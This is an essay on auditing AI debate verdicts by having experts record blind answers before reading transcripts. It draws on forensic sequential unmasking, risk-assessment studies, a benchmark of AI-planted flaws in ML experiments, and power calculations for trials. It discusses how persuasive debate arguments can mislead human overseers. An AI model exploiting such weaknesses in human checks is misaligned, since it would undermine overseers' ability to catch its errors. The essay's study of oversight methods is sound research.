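An expert can only answer blind before reading the debate, so answer-first adjudication collects a blind answer, then has the same expert read the debate and answer again. The blind answer keeps its value as long as nobody can change it afterwards. The second answer is harder to interpret, because an expert who changes her mind may have noticed her own mistake or fallen for the argument that misled the judge.

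### The procedure

1. The expert receives the question and the candidate answers. She records her answer, her confidence from 0 to 100 and her main reasons, or states that she can't settle the question. The auditor locks this record.
2. The auditor gives her the transcript but not the verdict.
3. She answers again. If her answer or her confidence has changed, she marks the passage that changed it and notes how she checked it. She might have repeated a calculation, looked up a source or simply found the argument convincing.
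4. A fresh expert takes the cases that are still unresolved.

Suppose the tired physicist with the rolling cans answers "ice" with a confidence of 70, giving friction as her reason. She then reads the point in the transcript about the energy that goes into spinning, works it out and changes her answer to "water". Her calculation is on file, so anyone can check it. Another physicist answers "water", then switches to "ice" after reading a page about viscous losses, only because the page sounded right. A fresh expert should review this second switch.

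Fresh experts should also take questions on which the first expert reversed a confident answer or still can't decide. They should answer without learning what the first expert thought. Otherwise, one bias can spread through a series of checks that are supposed to be independent, which *Biased and Biasing* calls a bias cascade.

The rule for choosing which cases go to fresh experts must not depend on the verdict, or it will bias the estimate in the same way as discrepant analysis. The auditor should also send these experts a random sample of the answers that didn't change.

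### What each answer can estimate

| Record | What the auditor can estimate from it |
|---|---|
| Blind answer | The failure rate, after correction for the blind error rate, e |
| Revised answer | The best available answer to each question |
| Change between the two, on real debates | How often reading changes an expert's answer, and in which direction |
| Change between the two, on known-answer debates | The correction rate and the misleading rate, separately for failed and sound debates |
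| Marked passages | Which claims change experts' minds, and how often the experts checked them |

In the simplest version of the running example, reading the debate changes 162 of 1,000 answers, 117 for the better and 45 for the worse. All 162 move toward the verdict, so the auditor can't tell from the direction of a change whether it was for the better. If a flawless fresh expert reviewed all 162, she would recover the 45 failures that the first experts caught before reading but missed afterwards. Together with the 40 that they still caught after reading, that makes 85, the same number that the blind answers had caught.

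So the auditor should estimate the failure rate from the blind answers and use the revised ones for other purposes, such as deciding which verdicts to overturn. To correct the revised disagreement rate as well, she needs values of a_F and a_C for revised answers, since experts who read the debate before forming any opinion may have different error rates.

The second answer also takes time. If a blind answer takes four hours and reading the debate adds one, 400 hours cover 80 debates instead of 100, and the typical error of the estimated failure rate rises from 5.9 to 6.6 percentage points. An auditor who only wants to monitor the effect of reading can ask a random third of her experts to read the transcript and answer again.

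### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a similar procedure, which *Sequential Unmasking* (2008) proposed for DNA evidence. Crime-scene samples are often ambiguous, and an examiner who already knows the suspect's profile may interpret an unclear feature as a match. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) illustrates the effect with a symbol that people read as a B after an A and as a 13 after a 14. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the crime-scene sample and writes down her findings before she sees the suspect's profile. The FBI adopted a similar procedure, called a linear approach, after it misidentified Brandon Mayfield.

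The 2008 proposal let examiners revise their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggested several possible limits, and called the stricter procedure linear sequential unmasking:

- The laboratory caps the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the whole analysis.
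- Examiners may add to their first analysis but not delete anything from it.
- Examiners state their confidence in each judgment beforehand. If they later want to change a confident one, another examiner reviews it blind, or the laboratory forbids the change altogether.

Dror and colleagues reasoned that an examiner can easily justify revising a judgment she called tentative, but has to explain a sudden change to one she called certain. They also pointed to an FBI study of fingerprint examiners in which one wrong identification included substantial revisions made after the examiner saw the reference print.

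A laboratory has to report one conclusion, so it must decide which changes to allow. An auditor can keep both answers, so she has little reason to cap revisions, since a cap would block good corrections along with bad ones. The confidence rule is more useful to her because it identifies the reversals that most need review by a fresh expert.

A later version, linear sequential unmasking-expanded, covers any kind of expert decision. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before hearing about the case. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from an American forensic research centre, presents a worksheet for applying the method in casework. By the same criteria,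 an expert auditing a debate would first see the sources, calculations and test cases the debaters relied on, then their speeches, and the verdict last or not at all, though nobody seems to have tried this.

The evidence that context sways forensic experts is much stronger than the evidence that unmasking protects their final conclusions. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners heard that an earlier evaluation had wrongly declared a match. They tended to abandon matches they had previously made themselves, so having already reached the opposite conclusion evidently didn't protect them from being swayed.

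In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), participants classified deaths from a single gunshot wound as, for example, suicides or homicides. They relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, and those who first reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the circumstances. The order in which they saw the two made no difference. But an autopsy gives little evidence of who fired a single shot, so participants may have been right to change their minds. The researchers expect order to matter little when the first evidence is nearly useless or decisive, so it may matter more in cases in between.

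*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) reports a more direct test, from criminal risk assessment. In the study, 308 people, most of them without experience of such work, assessed a fictional man convicted of rape. They filled in a standard questionnaire that predicts reoffending from facts such as age and criminal record, and learned that the man's risk was below average. They then chose how far their own assessment would depart from that score. Some also received details that the questionnaire doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, either at the start or after learning the score.

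| What participants saw | Share who departed from the score |
|---|---|
| Only the relevant facts | 48% |
| Everything at the start | 76% |
| Relevant facts first, other details after the score | 72% |

Nearly all the departures from the score were upward. Showing participants the extra details only after the score made little or no difference to their final assessments. The experiment doesn't test whether committing to an answer helps, because a departure from the score isn't necessarily a mistake and participants didn't record their own assessments before seeing the details. Only the answer an expert records before reading the debate is blind, and the experiment suggests that an auditor shouldn't expect her revised answer to stay independent just because she began without the transcript.

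### Do committed experts resist good corrections?

An expert who has written down an answer, with reasons and a confidence of 90, may be reluctant to admit that a debater has found her mistake. No study appears to have tested this with experts auditing AI debates.

The nearest evidence comes from several studies, cited by Oberlader and Verschuere, in which professionals replaced the results of risk questionnaires with their own judgment. They almost always rated the risk higher, and the final predictions became less accurate. Oberlader and Verschuere suggest that people overestimate their own accuracy. But these professionals hadn't necessarily committed to an answer before they saw the score. They may have trusted their own reading of the case file more than a questionnaire, and might have done so whichever they saw first.

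In experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, lay readers changed answers they had recorded before reading a debate. Readers who felt sure were harder to correct in the Rahman study, but they might have resisted correction even if they hadn't recorded an answer. Neither study had a comparison group that read the debate first, so we can't tell how much recording an answer matters.

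If commitment does make experts stubborn, it would also protect them from bad arguments. Suppose it prevents half of the revisions in the running example, good and bad alike. The experts would then finish with about 114 wrong answers instead of 78, but would miss about 38 failures instead of 60. The estimate from the blind answers wouldn't change.

An auditor can try to make it less embarrassing for experts to change their answers. She can keep them anonymous, pay them the same whether or not they change an answer, and ask anyone who keeps an answer to name the best argument against it. The replies would at least show whether those experts had read the other side.

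### Corrected or persuaded?

The closest thing to answer-first adjudication of AI-related work is a human check of *Tampered ML*, a test for AI models (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). The test pairs experiments from published machine-learning papers with versions that an AI model rewrote to include a deliberate flaw, such as tuning a method on the data meant for testing it. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder design in each pair. To find out whether the flaws were real, the researchers asked 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to review 210 pairs, one person per pair.

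Each reviewer first saw the two designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear. The researchers then revealed which design was the original and what the intended flaw was. The reviewer judged whether the pair was valid, meaning that the flaw was real and made the design clearly worse.

| Blind choice | Pairs | Valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
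|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 114 (93%) | 9 | 0 |
| Tampered design | 73 | 46 (63%) | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) | 4 | 4 |

On 46 pairs, a reviewer preferred the tampered design and later agreed that it had a serious flaw. Many of these reversals may have been genuine corrections, because the edits were small and their consequences easy to overlook. Once someone has explained that a method was tuned on its test data, a specialist can confirm the problem by checking the text.

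But the reviewers also had reason to go along with what they read. They knew from the start that one design in every pair contained a planted flaw, and they then read one side's explanation of it, with no rebuttal. In the practice example, reviewers who chose wrongly saw a message that the original was the "better" design. A reviewer who had chosen the tampered version could easily have concluded that she had missed something, even if her first reasons were sound.

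Which explanation is right makes a large difference to how many pairs count as valid. The reviewers judged 166 of the 210 pairs valid, or 79%, but the figure would be 57% if all 46 reversals were cases of persuasion. (The published estimate for the whole test is higher, at 86%, because Ebadian and colleagues deliberately sent reviewers a large share of the hardest pairs.) In 27 reviews, someone chose the tampered design and then didn't call the pair valid. This doesn't prove that people resist correction, because some of the intended flaws were probably not flaws, and reviewers often explained that the edited version was a legitimate alternative.

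The blind choices are still informative. When a reviewer had chosen the original, the pair was never later judged invalid. Reviewers also judged 90% of pairs valid after a high-confidence blind choice, 69% after a medium-confidence one and 46% after a low-confidence one, although only 13 choices were low-confidence. These percentages combine reviewers who had chosen the original with those who hadn't, so they don't show whether confident reviewers were less likely to change their minds.

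Invented flaws would help show whether reviewers were corrected or merely persuaded. For a random tenth of the pairs, the researchers could present the original as the tampered design and describe a plausible but false flaw in it. If reviewers accepted 10% of the false flaws and 63% of the intended ones, most of the reversals would be corrections. If they accepted 50% of the false ones, most of the agreement would carry little information. An auditor of debates can run a similar test by counting how many reversals were right on questions with known answers. She can also check whether reversals based on redoing a calculation are right more often than those based on a convincing passage, and use the result to decide which reversals in the real audit need a fresh expert.

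### Endorsements and measurements

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes, calls an expert's answer an endorsement if the expert could see the machine's verdict while answering, and a measurement if the verdict was hidden. An endorsement means that a clinician checked the verdict and did not object.

The study's physician, who was also one of its authors, agreed with the machine on all 24 items that displayed its verdict. The physician also graded how serious it would be to leave each of 20 facts out of a patient's notes, this time without seeing the machine's grades, and matched the machine on 14. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that hiding the verdict caused the gap, but it does show why readers need to know whether the expert could see the machine's answer.

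A second session came close to answer-first adjudication. The physician graded another 24 facts blind and matched the machine on nine. The researchers then showed the physician the machine's grade and reasoning for the other 15. The physician changed five grades to match the machine's and kept ten, which raised the number of matches to 14. The effect was greater on the ten facts that had triggered the system's alarms. The machine had graded all ten critical. The physician agreed on one before seeing the machine's reasoning and on six afterwards.

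At least some of those five changes look like real corrections. The physician had spent only about 20 seconds on each fact. One fact, that a patient had been coughing a lot for two days, seemed minor until the physician considered it alongside signs of a possible blood clot in the patient's calf. But the physician reconsidered only the disagreements, so the number of matches could rise but not fall. The study reports both sets of figures, with the blind ones first, and an auditor should do the same.

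An expert who answers after reading the transcript, but without seeing the verdict, has still read the arguments that led to it. Her answer is only partly blind, so auditors should report such answers separately from the blind ones.

### Separate panels

An auditor could instead use two panels, one that answers the questions without seeing the debates and one that reads the debates first. By the earlier time estimates, this also takes about five hours per debate. The experts who read first have no earlier answer to defend, and those who never see the debates can't put in less effort in the expectation that the debaters will do the work for them later.

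The drawback of using separate panels is that the auditor can't see whether any expert changed her mind. Two blind experts who each err independently on 15% of yes-or-no questions will give different answers to about a quarter of them, so a disagreement between a blind expert and an exposed expert may not be due to the transcript. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If reading the debate corrects 5% of all answers and makes another 5% wrong, the two panels will have the same error rate even though reading changed one answer in ten.

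Answer-first adjudication is better for learning how the transcript affects an expert. Separate panels are better if an auditor plans to run cheap exposed audits later. Experts in those audits will read the debate first, so she needs to know the error rates of experts who do that.

### A trial on known-answer debates

A randomised trial could measure how reading the debate changes experts' error rates, and whether answering first matters. The groups could follow Oberlader and Verschuere's design, with one group answering without reading the transcript, one reading it before answering, and one answering first and then reading it. All three groups would be given the same debates, on questions with known answers, and nobody would see a verdict.

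The main comparison is a_F, the error rate on debates whose verdict was wrong. Suppose blind experts err on 15% of these and the researchers want to detect a rise to 35% among those who read first. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of failed debates in each group must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.15)² ≈ 70

This assumes that a different expert judges each debate. If each expert judges k failed debates and her errors have a correlation of r, the number of failed debates needed in each group grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With five failed debates per expert and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 98 failed debates and 20 experts.

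The groups can share the same failed debates, but if 10% of verdicts are wrong, the researchers must still run about 700 debates on questions with known answers to collect 70 failures, or nearly 1,000 to collect 98. This mostly takes computing and judges' time. The researchers must identify the failures from the known answers, not from experts' objections to the verdicts.

The trial also needs sound debates, partly so that experts don't learn that the winning argument is usually false. Researchers would compare the two groups' final error rates on these debates to find out whether committing to an answer first makes experts resist good corrections. Detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 6% takes about 370 sound debates per group. With 70 failed debates added to each group, the group that reads first would need 440 hours and the group that answers first would need 2,200. Both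 totals would be higher if each expert judged several debates.

Researchers could save time by shrinking the blind group, because experts who answer first also provide blind answers. They should keep a small blind group to check whether experts try less hard when they know they can revise. Some experts will also change their answers simply because they look again, as the dermatopathologists did in the biopsy trial. Researchers should therefore ask a random subset of the answer-first group to reconsider their answers once before they receive the transcript.

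For each failed debate, someone who knows the correct answer should record whether the losing debater identified the real flaw. The effect could be opposite in debates where the debater did and debates where they didn't, and an average over all 70 failures could hide that difference. To measure each effect as precisely as the overall average, the researchers would need about 70 failed debates of each kind.
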